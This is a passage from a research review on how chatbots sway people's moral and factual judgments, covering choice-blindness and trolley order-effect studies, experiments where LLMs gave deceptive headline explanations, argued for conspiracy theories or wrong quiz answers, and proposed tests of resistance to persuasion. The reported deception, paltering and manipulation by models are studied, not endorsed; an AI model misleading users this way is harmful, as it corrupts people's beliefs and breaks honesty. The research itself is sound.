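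People who think an answer is balanced have little reason to ask for another. Krügel and colleagues also propose that chatbots present both sides without being asked, but a chatbot would first have to recognise that the user is facing a moral dilemma. If it doesn't, an inexperienced user may not realise that there is another side.

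## How stable are moral and philosophical judgments without AI, and does expertise protect them?

People sometimes change their minds about moral questions without a chatbot's influence, so the counterarguments may not have caused all the reversals that Tamura and colleagues found. Experiments that randomly assign people to opposite arguments avoid this problem, because both groups should waver about equally. But even in those experiments, it matters how settled the judgments were beforehand. If the order of two questions can shift people about as far as a chatbot does, the chatbot may not be especially persuasive.

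### Arguing against one's own answers

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to test how firmly people hold the moral views they report. They asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, such as whether protecting citizens' personal integrity is more important than promoting their welfare. The others rated issues then in the news, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

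A slip of paper lightly glued to the first page showed some of the statements and covered reversed versions of them. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and came off. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings were unchanged, but the reversed statements had replaced the originals. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should be permitted to. The experimenter asked each participant to read out and explain three answers, two of which were reversed.

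Participants noticed 34% of the reversals on the spot when the statements were principles and 49% when they were current issues. After explaining the trick, the researchers also counted any reversal that participants claimed to have found suspicious. Even then, participants caught at most half of the reversals in either group, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Those who did notice usually thought they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

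Many participants went on to defend the reversed position, so carelessness alone may not explain why they missed the change. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged the transcripts independently, and all agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when participants had held a strong opinion, originally answering 1 or 9, they missed 31% of the reversals.

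This doesn't mean that people change sides this often when left alone, because participants saw false evidence of their own opinion, and it is often sensible to trust a written record over memory. To measure ordinary drift, researchers would have to ask people the same questions twice without a trick in between. Hall and colleagues also don't report ratings from after the conversation, so participants may have defended an answer they took to be theirs without changing their view. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) write in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that in other experiments of this kind, people even came to prefer the option that researchers had swapped in, at least for a few seconds.

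The experiment does show that people can give fluent reasons for a position they didn't choose, so their reasons for agreeing with a chatbot may not be what led them to agree. Krügel and colleagues suspect this happened in their experiment on advice with and without arguments. Among people who followed advice that came with an argument, those who thought it was from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who thought it was from a moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). The advice was identical, and participants gave ChatGPT a lower rating for moral authority. The researchers think people followed the advice first and then justified this to themselves by finding it plausible, since they couldn't appeal to ChatGPT's authority. But people may also have expected less from a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised.

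### Do philosophers have steadier judgments?

Philosophers often test moral theories against judgments about cases like the switch and the bridge. When experiments found that irrelevant details influence these judgments, some philosophers replied that the participants were laypeople and that trained philosophers would do better. This reply is called the expertise defence.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether expertise protects moral judgments by giving philosophers and two comparison groups the same pairs of cases in different orders. People who read the push case first tended to judge the switch case more harshly, so they were more likely to rate the two acts the same. The table shows how many did so.

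| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The differences between the groups' order effects were well within what chance could produce, so there is no evidence that ethicists are more susceptible than anyone else, or that their expertise protects them. The researchers found similar effects with other familiar pairs of cases, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree and one who hits a girl.

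The order of the cases even seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. This would explain why pushing someone in front of the trolley is worse than switching the trolley to another track. Of the philosophers who had seen the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the push case first.

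### Familiarity and time to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, then looked for conditions that would reduce the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated the switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was either the push or a version in which pulling a lever drops someone into the trolley's path.

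The average rating of the switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. So reading one other case beforehand moved the average from the good side of the scale to just past the neutral midpoint. The order hardly affected ratings of the push (5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second).

The change at the switch is 0.62 standard deviations. For comparison, Lyu and colleagues found gaps of 0.90 and 0.98 between people who had just discussed 20 dilemmas with opposing chatbots. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the first comes from one rating of one case and the others from scores based on 20 dilemmas. Still, 0.62 would seem like a large effect if a chatbot had caused it.

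If chatbots mainly influence judgments that are already unstable, their advice should have more effect in the switch dilemma than in the bridge dilemma. Ikeda found this in Japan, but Krügel and colleagues found the opposite in their first American experiment. General instability therefore doesn't easily explain the large effect of advice in the bridge dilemma.

To see whether reflection would reduce the effect of order, Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and to think about how they would respond to other versions of the case. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long over the cases as the others and were less likely to rate the two acts as equivalent (39% against 54%), so the instructions probably made them think. But the researchers found no evidence that the order mattered less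 to them.

Philosophers who were familiar with the questions didn't show detectably smaller order effects either. This was true of the 77% who said they already knew about trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect, the 40% who said they had a stable opinion on them, and the 20% who claimed expertise. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts as equivalent when the switch came first and 56% when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The specialists' order effect was larger, but only 99 specialists were in this comparison and the difference between the groups wasn't quite significant (p = 0.06).

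The comparisons among philosophers could have missed a modest benefit of expertise. The comparison between philosophers and other academics had a much better chance of detecting one, and one analysis found weak evidence of slightly smaller order effects for philosophers (p = 0.08). All the participants had graduate degrees, so this experiment doesn't compare philosophers with the general public, but the 2012 study made that comparison and found no advantage for philosophers.

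The earlier effect of case order on philosophers' endorsement of principles did not reappear. They endorsed the doctrine of double effect at about the same rate whichever case they saw first (59% and 62%). But only 66 of them took part under conditions close to those of the first study, too few to show whether that study's result was due to chance.

Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. Some participants instead read the same options described by how many people would die. In the first such choice they faced, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the options described people being saved, and 79% took it when they described people dying. Among the other academics, the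 figures were 43% and 83%.

These reactions may be partly rational. David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than one that saves exactly 200. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts should know that the numbers are exact. They add that if this reading explained the results, the wording should have had the same effect on the second choice people faced, but those answers were closer to an even split.

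### Some signs of protection

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found a possible advantage for philosophers. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five well-known biases, using a new scenario for each bias. In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers, and a man on a pier could divert it by making a loud noise, but the shark would then kill a fisherman. Participants said whether the man should make the noise, and the wording after "which will result in" mentioned either the five being saved or the fisherman being killed.

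This difference in wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. But an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when it is about the same size in both. Across all five scenarios, the wording influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for laypeople, but not significantly so. In an online discussion of the results, Wiegmann conceded to Schwitzgebel that the shark finding would not survive a correction for testing several effects, though he would bet on it holding up in a new study.

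Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers probably have an advantage in some cases, but nobody can tell which cases without testing. Even this conclusion seems slightly too favorable to philosophers, given how uncertain Horvath and Wiegmann's best example is.

Kauppinen's *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?* defends the standard method of normative ethics against critics who draw on these experiments. Judging philosophers' expertise entirely by quick ratings on a questionnaire does seem unfair, since they usually compare many cases and expose their conclusions to colleagues' objections. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves wouldn't expect Thomson's verdicts on the trolley problem to depend on the order of the cases. But a chatbot's user is more like someone filling in a questionnaire than someone spending years on a problem.

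### Would ethical literacy help?

Krügel and colleagues propose that people need "ethical literacy" as well as digital literacy. They think many people are open to a chatbot's moral advice because they lack firm moral convictions. Their experiment didn't test this, because it didn't compare people with stronger and weaker convictions.

The studies without AI suggest that general conviction isn't enough to keep moral judgments stable. In the park, people who said they had strong moral opinions were no better than others at noticing the reversals. In the trolley experiment, neither specialising in ethics nor having a stable opinion made philosophers less sensitive to the order of the cases.

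A strong opinion on the particular question may help more. Participants in the park caught more reversals on statements they had rated closer to the ends of the scale (the correlation was 0.25 for principles and 0.45 for current issues). But Hall and colleagues point out that these reversals may just have been easier to spot, because the trick changed extreme answers more, turning a 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4. Politically active people noticed more of the reversals on current issues than on abstract principles, which suggests that involvement with an issue helps.

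But firm convictions are a doubtful goal for education, because they can also make people ignore good arguments. Teaching people to evaluate arguments would be a better goal, and the evidence on that skill is more encouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups, including schoolteachers, at evaluating arguments and evidence. They also cite a 2010 study in which philosophers did better on a test of simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers.

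These skills could help with some kinds of misleading argument even if they don't make people's reactions to cases more stable. Someone who knows the main objections to utilitarianism can supply the ones a slanted argument for pushing the man leaves out. They will also know that both sides have a serious case, so they may not treat a chatbot's recommendation as settling the matter. Neither advantage would show up in a test of order effects, because such a test contains no argument to evaluate.

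The evidence for this remedy is still indirect. People who are good at reasoning may be more likely to study philosophy, so Kuhn's result doesn't show that training caused the difference. Philosophers' training also takes years, and a short course for chatbot users might achieve much less. The order effects show that philosophers' judgments can be unstable, but not that misleading arguments would fool them.

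### Philosophical questions outside ethics

A brief search found no experiment in which an AI argued with people about free will or consciousness. The search didn't cover decision theory, which studies how to choose rationally, often under uncertainty. The disaster choices resemble problems in decision theory, because people had to weigh a certain outcome against a gamble, but they didn't involve AI.

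*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) has the nearest design. In its four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it. They then discussed it with a chatbot instructed to argue either that it was true or that it was false, and rated their belief again. Researchers could use the same procedure for free will, for example by asking people how confident they are that nobody could ever have acted otherwise and assigning them a chatbot that argues for or against this. The results might not match, because a conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and people can often check the evidence for it.

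It is hard to predict whether people would be easier to sway on questions about consciousness or free will than on moral ones. They may feel less strongly about consciousness than about pushing a man off a bridge, and so have less reason to resist an argument. They may also never have considered the question, and so defer more readily to a chatbot that seems to know the subject. But a dispute about free will rarely requires a decision, so people could stay undecided more comfortably than in a trolley dilemma.

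Irrelevant influences can also affect specialists' judgments on these questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention a 2011 study by Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, which found that more extraverted philosophical experts were more likely to think that people can be free and morally responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. But a stable personality trait like extraversion could bias someone's opinion while keeping it steady, so this finding doesn't show how easily an argument would change it.

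## Do experiments built on false factual claims tell us how people handle misleading moral arguments?

Researchers know more about deception on factual questions than on moral ones, because on factual questions they can have a model argue for a claim they know is false and count how many people believe it. Whether these findings carry over to moral questions depends on what was wrong with the arguments that fooled people.

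### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how people respond when an AI fact-checker is wrong. In the study, 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines, some true and some false, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, they saw the AI's feedback and could revise their rating. The feedback was wrong about half the time. 289 participants saw only a verdict of true or false, and the other 300 also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

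The researchers got these explanations by having GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for every headline. One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported this claim by describing a bus tour with a different name.

Readers can calculate the average ratings after the feedback from the regression tables in an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024).

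| Feedback from the AI | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Correct verdict with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Wrong verdict with explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

When the verdicts were correct, people rated true headlines about two points more believable than false ones. Wrong verdicts almost eliminated this difference, and when they came with explanations, people found false headlines slightly more believable than true ones. Most of the change came from the verdicts, since adding an explanation to a wrong verdict lowered ratings of true headlines and raised ratings of false ones by only about a quarter of a point each.

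Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones. Deceptive explanations changed ratings of false headlines by an average of 0.68 points, compared with 0.39 for honest explanations, and ratings of true headlines by 0.94 points, compared with 0.54. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional.

A simpler reason is that people's first ratings were often roughly right. If ratings only moved towards the AI's verdict, the final averages imply that people started at about 2.0 for false headlines and 3.3 for true ones. An honest explanation of a false headline could then lower the average rating by one point at most, whereas a deceptive one could raise it by three. So the larger changes don't show that deceptive explanations are more convincing, because they may only reflect the greater room for ratings to move.

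### What an answer key adds

The last column of the table shows discernment, which is how well people distinguish true claims from false ones. A warning could make people more distrustful without improving their discernment. Suppose it lowered every rating by half a point. After a wrong verdict with an explanation, the average rating for false headlines would be 2.14 instead of 2.64, and a researcher who had tested only false headlines would conclude that the warning worked. But ratings for true headlines would fall by the same amount, so the difference would still be −0.28.

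With an answer key, researchers can also tell which changes of mind did harm. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the correct answer on randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the rest. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

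Quiz takers chose the correct answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it and 54.3% of the time when Claude argued against it. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 64.6%. The 34-point gap for Claude is close to the 38-point gap between people who read ChatGPT's opposing arguments about the bridge.

In the bridge dilemma, nobody could say which group had been misled. Liu and colleagues used a quiz, where they could measure accuracy, and found that Claude's truthful arguments raised it and its deceptive ones lowered it, compared with people who took the quiz alone. A company that tested a safeguard this way would see whether it removed the harm from deceptive arguments, the benefit from truthful ones, or both.

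The quiz doesn't show that people were good at recognising deceptive arguments, though. Someone who already knows the answer will agree with a truthful partner and disagree with a deceptive one without considering either partner's reasons.

### Do people notice when an explanation doesn't support its conclusion?

The headline experiment's comparison of logically valid and invalid explanations is the part most relevant to moral arguments. Danry and colleagues called an explanation valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was correct. GPT-3 labeled the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland" false on the grounds that Biden had never visited troops there. This explanation is valid because the verdict follows from the premise, even though the premise is false. The explanation about the bus tour was invalid, because the tour could be real even if nobody had announced an Abort-a-Palooza.

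People believed false headlines an estimated 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). Validity made no detectable difference to belief in true headlines. The researchers conclude that an explanation must be logical to convince people of something false, and recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments.

This is the closest the factual experiments come to testing whether people notice bad reasoning, but the evidence is weak. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so nobody compared a valid and an invalid argument for the same claim. In the 2024 version's list, only four of the 11 false headlines had a valid deceptive explanation. The seven with invalid ones included reports that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay and that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize. People may have doubted these reports whatever the explanation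 said. The text also says the analysis left out ratings from people who saw no explanations, but the regression table lists all 11,780 ratings, including those.

Another analysis suggests that explanations are more persuasive when they seem to support their verdicts. The researchers had GPT-4 estimate how likely the public would be to see each premise as supporting the verdict, and how likely people would be to believe the premise. Explanations that scored higher on apparent support changed people's beliefs more, but the believability of the premises had no detectable effect. If moral arguments work in the same way, an argument with a gap in its reasoning that is hard to notice may persuade people about as well as a valid one.

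### Misleading people with true statements

The four conspiracy experiments in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) show that a model can mislead people without saying much that is false. In the first, 1,092 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. On a scale from 0 to 100, average belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two changes could easily be due to chance. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

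True conclusions had an advantage in producing large changes. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and the two versions of the chatbot as about equally unbiased.

In a later experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Explicitly false claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the checkable claims it made for conspiracy theories. The average increase in belief fell from 11.9 to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories stayed about as effective as before. Part of the drop in belief increase came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it. When the model followed its instructions,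 it still had 64% of its usual effect.

Costello and colleagues use the term paltering for creating a false impression with true statements. A model can make a slanted argument by emphasising suspicious facts and leaving out the context that explains them. The researchers distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion, and point out that a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time can miss the deception.

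False claims don't seem to be what makes political arguments persuasive either. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with more inaccurate claims were not detectably more persuasive once the analysis controlled for the total number of claims. The most persuasive versions of the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% of these were inaccurate. The falsehoods may be a side effect of producing so many claims.

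### Taking the laptop advice apart

Moral arguments usually combine factual premises with at least one moral premise. Either kind of premise can be faulty, and so can the inference from the premises to the conclusion. A short example is the four-sentence selfish advice that Landes and colleagues tested, which recommends selling the laptop online instead of to the uncle.

| Part of the argument | Kind of claim | What a fact-check would find |
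|---|---|---|
| The online price is $100 higher | Factual | True |
| The money could pay for upgrades or education | Factual | True |
| The uncle "will likely understand" | Factual (a prediction) | No evidence either way |
| The online offer is a "fair market opportunity" | Partly moral | Nothing to check, if "fair" means morally fair |
| Breaking an agreement is fine if you gain and the other person will understand | Moral, and unstated | Nothing to check |
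| The seller has promised the laptop to the uncle | Factual, and left out | Nothing to check |

A careful fact-checker would object only to the prediction about the uncle. The model had no basis for it, because the dilemma doesn't describe what he is like. In real life, the seller could ask him, and his answer would matter because a purely factual premise can decide a moral question. If he doesn't mind, he can release the seller from the promise, and most of the moral problem disappears. If he does mind, the advice leaves the obvious objection unanswered.

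A fact-check would not catch the remaining faults. The statements about money show that selling online is profitable, but concluding what the seller should do also requires the unstated moral premise. People will disagree about whether this premise is mistaken. A utilitarian might accept something like it if the uncle loses little and nobody's trust suffers, while a Kantian would probably reject it. But both should agree that the promise is relevant, and the advice never mentions it.

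A fact-check could even favour the wrong argument. The altruistic advice included a prediction that the uncle's gratitude would bring people more joy than the extra money "ever could". This prediction has no more support than the one about the uncle's understanding and is worded more confidently, so the altruistic advice looks worse if judged only on its facts. But it does mention the promise, and participants rated its quality far higher.

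### Why the findings might carry over

People seem to defer in similar ways on factual and moral questions. In the headline experiment, the gap in ratings between people who got wrong verdicts and people who got correct ones was about 70% as large without explanations as with them. In the 2024 version of the paper, another 610 people judged trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black, and explanations did not detectably make wrong verdicts more harmful. Krügel and colleagues likewise found that advice about the bridge dilemma worked about as well without an argument as with one.

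Deferring on factual questions is often sensible. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who says there are more than four phases of matter, which hardly anyone could verify personally. Someone who gets good factual answers from a chatbot every day may also accept its answers to moral questions.

False premises are common in moral arguments too. If a chatbot falsely tells the seller that the uncle has already bought another laptop, the seller may break the promise because of it. There is little reason to think people would be better at catching this claim in moral advice than in a news story, so the factual experiments should be a fair guide to how people handle false premises in moral arguments.

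People can look up facts but not moral answers, a difference that matters much less in these experiments than in ordinary life. Liu and colleagues banned quiz takers from searching the web or using other AI tools. The quiz takers had to rely on what they already knew and how plausible each argument sounded, just as people do when they read an argument about the bridge.

### Why they might not

Factual persuasion may depend on giving people new information. *Just the Facts* (2026) asked people why a chatbot had persuaded them to doubt a conspiracy theory. The overwhelming majority mentioned its facts, evidence and logic, while far fewer mentioned its trustworthiness or expertise. These explanations may be unreliable, since people in the trolley experiments were poor judges of what had influenced them. But the trolley and laptop dilemmas already include the important facts, so advice on them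 must persuade people mostly without new information. Reasons might therefore matter less for these dilemmas than for conspiracy theories, or different kinds of reasons might matter.

Trust in AI may also play a different role in moral questions than in factual ones. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and trust also strengthened the effect of wrong verdicts on headlines. Ikeda and Tamura's team found no such relationship for moral dilemmas, but their studies were smaller and took place in Japan, so the subject matter may not explain the difference.

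A factual adviser can also lose credibility when people catch it in a mistake. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, which Liu and colleagues attribute to people discovering that it was unreliable. In the experiments with AdviceAI, a record of absurd advice did not detectably change how closely people followed its final recommendation. A chatbot that gives plausible but arbitrary advice on contested moral questions would be even harder to catch, because none of its answers would be clearly wrong.

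Corrections that work for false facts are hard to apply to moral arguments. After the first conspiracy experiment, the researchers told participants who had heard the case for their theory that the model had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. Average belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. If the laptop advice misled someone, researchers could remind them of the promise and withdraw the prediction about the uncle, but they couldn't tell them that selling online is wrong without taking a side on the moral question.

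Developers face the same difficulty. In another conspiracy experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when researchers instructed it to argue for them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. A model can refuse to promote a claim it recognises as false, but on the bridge dilemma it would have to refuse to argue for either side or decide which one is correct.

We can learn little from a change of mind when we have no correct answer to compare it with, as the chatbot used by Teng and colleagues shows. The chatbot could push two people in opposite directions about the same act, but the main aim stated in its instructions was to make each rating "more justified and more reflective". If the ratings had concerned the truth of a headline, the researchers could have checked whether the conversations improved them. As it is, nobody can say whether a participant who moved from 8 to 7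 had become more thoughtful or had just given way.

These differences matter more for some faults than for others. The headline and quiz experiments are good evidence that people will accept false premises in moral arguments, and the conspiracy experiments are reasonable evidence that omissions can mislead them. The evidence on unsound reasoning in factual arguments is too weak to apply to moral ones with any confidence. Factual experiments are least informative about advice that argues for an arbitrarily chosen side, because a factual argument for the wrong side has a false conclusion, whereas a good argument for either side of the bridge dilemma may have nothing wrong with it.

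### Is there a moral error to detect?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a moral conclusion can be false in the way a headline can. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. On this view, if pushing the man is wrong, then anyone a chatbot convinces otherwise is mistaken, just like someone who believes a false headline.

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts of this kind, but most still think moral judgments can be mistaken. The philosopher J. L. Mackie held one of the more radical views, that ordinary claims about right and wrong are all false because nothing in the world makes them true. If he is right, an argument that persuades someone to switch from one such claim to its opposite replaces one false belief with another, without making their beliefs less accurate.

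Expressivists think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude such as disapproval rather than describing a fact. But an attitude can depend on a false belief or conflict with a person's other attitudes. Other anti-realists judge a moral view by what the person would accept after reflecting on their own values. Suppose the seller cares about keeping his word, but sells the laptop online because the advice distracted him from the promise. He has made a mistake by his own standards, even if there are no moral facts. Sharma and colleagues used a similar standard to define distorted value judgments.

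The dispute therefore affects some parts of a moral argument more than others. Realists and anti-realists can agree that the uncle either has or hasn't bought another laptop. They can also agree on whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and usually on whether an argument has left out something the reader cares about. They disagree about whether a person who knows all the facts, reasons well and has consistent values could still reach the wrong conclusion. Even if realists are right that this can happen, an experimenter couldn't score that kind of error on a contested question.

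### Testing the same people on both kinds of claim

The best evidence would come from an experiment in which the same AI gave the same people misleading arguments about both factual and moral questions. Two searches of recent preprints found no such study.

Venerina and colleagues partly addressed this question by replacing the line comparisons in Asch's original experiments with moral dilemmas. In Asch's experiments, anyone who went along with a wrong majority gave a plainly incorrect answer about the length of a line. With the dilemmas, the AI's answers contradicted common opinion instead of a measurable fact. None of the participants also judged lines, so the experiment can't show whether people conform less on moral questions than on factual ones.

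Comparing results across studies isn't a good substitute. The similar gaps in the quiz and the bridge dilemma come from different kinds of conversation, and only the quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Danry and colleagues found that explanations strengthened deception about headlines but did not detectably strengthen it about trivia. Since results can differ even between two kinds of factual claim, they might well not carry over to arguments about promises.

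Researchers could settle much of this by giving each participant a mixture of headlines and moral dilemmas. An AI would take a randomly chosen side on each, sometimes with reasons and sometimes without. Comparing the sizes of the shifts in participants' ratings directly wouldn't mean much, because a point on a scale from false to true isn't the same as a point on a scale from wrong to right. But the researchers could see whether adding reasons makes a difference in both cases, and whether people who follow wrong verdicts on headlines also tend to follow arbitrary recommendations on dilemmas. If they do, a test using headlines already known to be true or false could help identify who is easily swayed on questions without an answer key.

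## How can resistance be measured without a correct answer?

Researchers can measure resistance without a correct answer by comparing people's judgments with those of people who heard the other side, with the quality of the argument, or with what the same people think after hearing much more. Several published experiments include such comparisons, though their main aim was to show that advice influences people, not to measure how well people resist it. There are ideas for other measures, but nobody seems to have tried them.

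### The side-swap test

In a side-swap test, researchers randomly give some people an argument for an act and others an argument against it. The score is the share who approve of the act in the first group minus the share in the second. A score of 0 means that the side people heard made no difference to the approval rate, and a score of 1 means that everyone in the first group approved and no one in the second did. Krügel and colleagues' figures for ChatGPT's advice on the bridge dilemma give a score of 0.63 − 0.25 = 0.38.

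With about 100 people in each group, a measured score of 0.38 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the true score could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.51. A safeguard that lowered the score to 0.30 might be well worth having, but researchers would need about 1,000 people in each of four groups (both sides, with and without the safeguard) to detect that drop reliably.

People can also get a low score for bad reasons. If the chatbot argues weakly for both sides, its readers will look resistant, so scores are comparable only when people read the same arguments. People who never change their minds will score 0, the best possible score. And the score doesn't show what moved people. In the follow-up experiment by Krügel and colleagues, the score was 0.43 when ChatGPT gave an argument and 0.54 when it gave only a recommendation.

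It isn't even obvious that 0 is the right target, since people who hear a good argument should sometimes change their minds.

### How far should a good argument move anyone?

We can work this out with Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that pushing the man is right, or odds of 2 to 3. (Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can read "right" as "what I would accept on reflection".) The reader then receives a good argument for pushing. To apply the rule, the reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of receiving that argument if pushing is right divided by the probability of receiving it if pushing is wrong.

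Suppose the argument comes from a friend who makes up her mind before explaining her reasons, and who reaches the right answer to such questions 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds rise from 2:3 to 8:3, so the reader should now be 73% confident that pushing is right.

Now suppose the argument comes from a chatbot that picks a side at random and can write a good argument for either side 95% of the time. The chance of receiving a good argument for pushing is 0.5 × 0.95 whether pushing is right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the reader should stay at 40%.

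The essay *The Bottom Line* describes someone hired by the owner of one of two boxes to argue that it contains a diamond. He fixes his conclusion before looking for reasons, so his argument is evidence only of which owner paid him more. Similarly, the chatbot's recommendation is evidence only of which side it happened to pick.

Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* argues that if false arguments in some field sound as convincing to you as true ones, then an argument's being convincing is no evidence that it is true, and you should ignore it and keep your earlier belief. The essay applies this to unorthodox theories of ancient history. On this view, a person who gets a perfect side-swap score by being stubborn may be behaving sensibly.

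dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, replies that it is often hard to argue convincingly for something false. Suppose the chatbot can write a good argument 90% of the time for the right side but only 60% of the time for the wrong one. The likelihood ratio is then 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5, which takes the reader from 40% to 50%. How much a reader should move therefore depends on how much harder it is to argue well for the wrong side. In the bridge dilemma, where both sides have had able defenders for decades, it is probably not much harder.

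These calculations use only the fact that a good argument arrived, not its content. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, discusses an arguer who says only true things about the box but chooses which ones to mention. If boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp, then a blue stamp is evidence of a diamond, even if the arguer is paid to point it out. The listener just has to allow for the signs the arguer left out.

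Someone reading about the bridge can judge an argument better than someone who can't inspect the box, because the description contains all the facts. If an argument makes them notice something they had overlooked, such as the man's claim not to be used to stop the trolley, they can see for themselves that it matters. They then have a reason to change their mind even if the chatbot chose its side at random.

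A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that readers compare an argument with the case they would expect from the same arguer if the evidence were evenly balanced. Under this rule, a reader becomes more confident in the conclusion if the actual case is better than that, less confident if it is worse, and otherwise keeps the same view. But the arguments for and against pushing could both be better than readers expected, and then the views of two careful groups who each read one side would rightly diverge. The ideal side-swap score may therefore be somewhat above 0, and nobody knows by how much.

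### The flaw-discrimination test

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether it follows from the reasons given. The flaw-discrimination test relies on this agreement. Researchers measure how far people's views shift after a sound argument and after a flawed argument for the same conclusion, then subtract the second figure from the first.

The third experiment by Landes and colleagues, which varied the reasons given for selfish advice, can be scored in this way. Good reasons beat absurd ones by 16.8 points but beat no reasons by only 3, which is within the margin of error. The 16.8-point gap is less impressive than it looks, because people only had to be suspicious of absurd reasons, such as those involving fortune-telling squirrels, to produce it.

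A useful test needs flaws that a reader could miss. One approach is to write pairs of arguments that are almost identical, like these two for selling the laptop online:

- It is acceptable to break a small agreement when the other person loses little by it. Your uncle would lose little. So it is acceptable to sell the laptop online.
- It is common to break a small agreement when the other person loses little by it. Your uncle would lose little. So it is acceptable to sell the laptop online.

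The first argument's conclusion follows from its premises, although a Kantian would reject the first premise. The second argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because people commonly do things they shouldn't. Utilitarians and Kantians can agree that only the first conclusion follows. The arguments differ by one word, so length, tone and vividness can't explain any difference in how much they change people's views.

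The first argument is valid but not necessarily sound, since soundness also requires true premises. A careful Kantian who rejects the opening premise will be unmoved by either argument and score 0, the same score as someone who wasn't paying attention. Researchers would need several pairs for each conclusion, built on different moral premises, so that most people would see at least one sound argument whose premises they could accept. They would also need to avoid flaws that a charitable reader could repair by supplying an obvious missing premise, because most everyday arguments have unstated premises.

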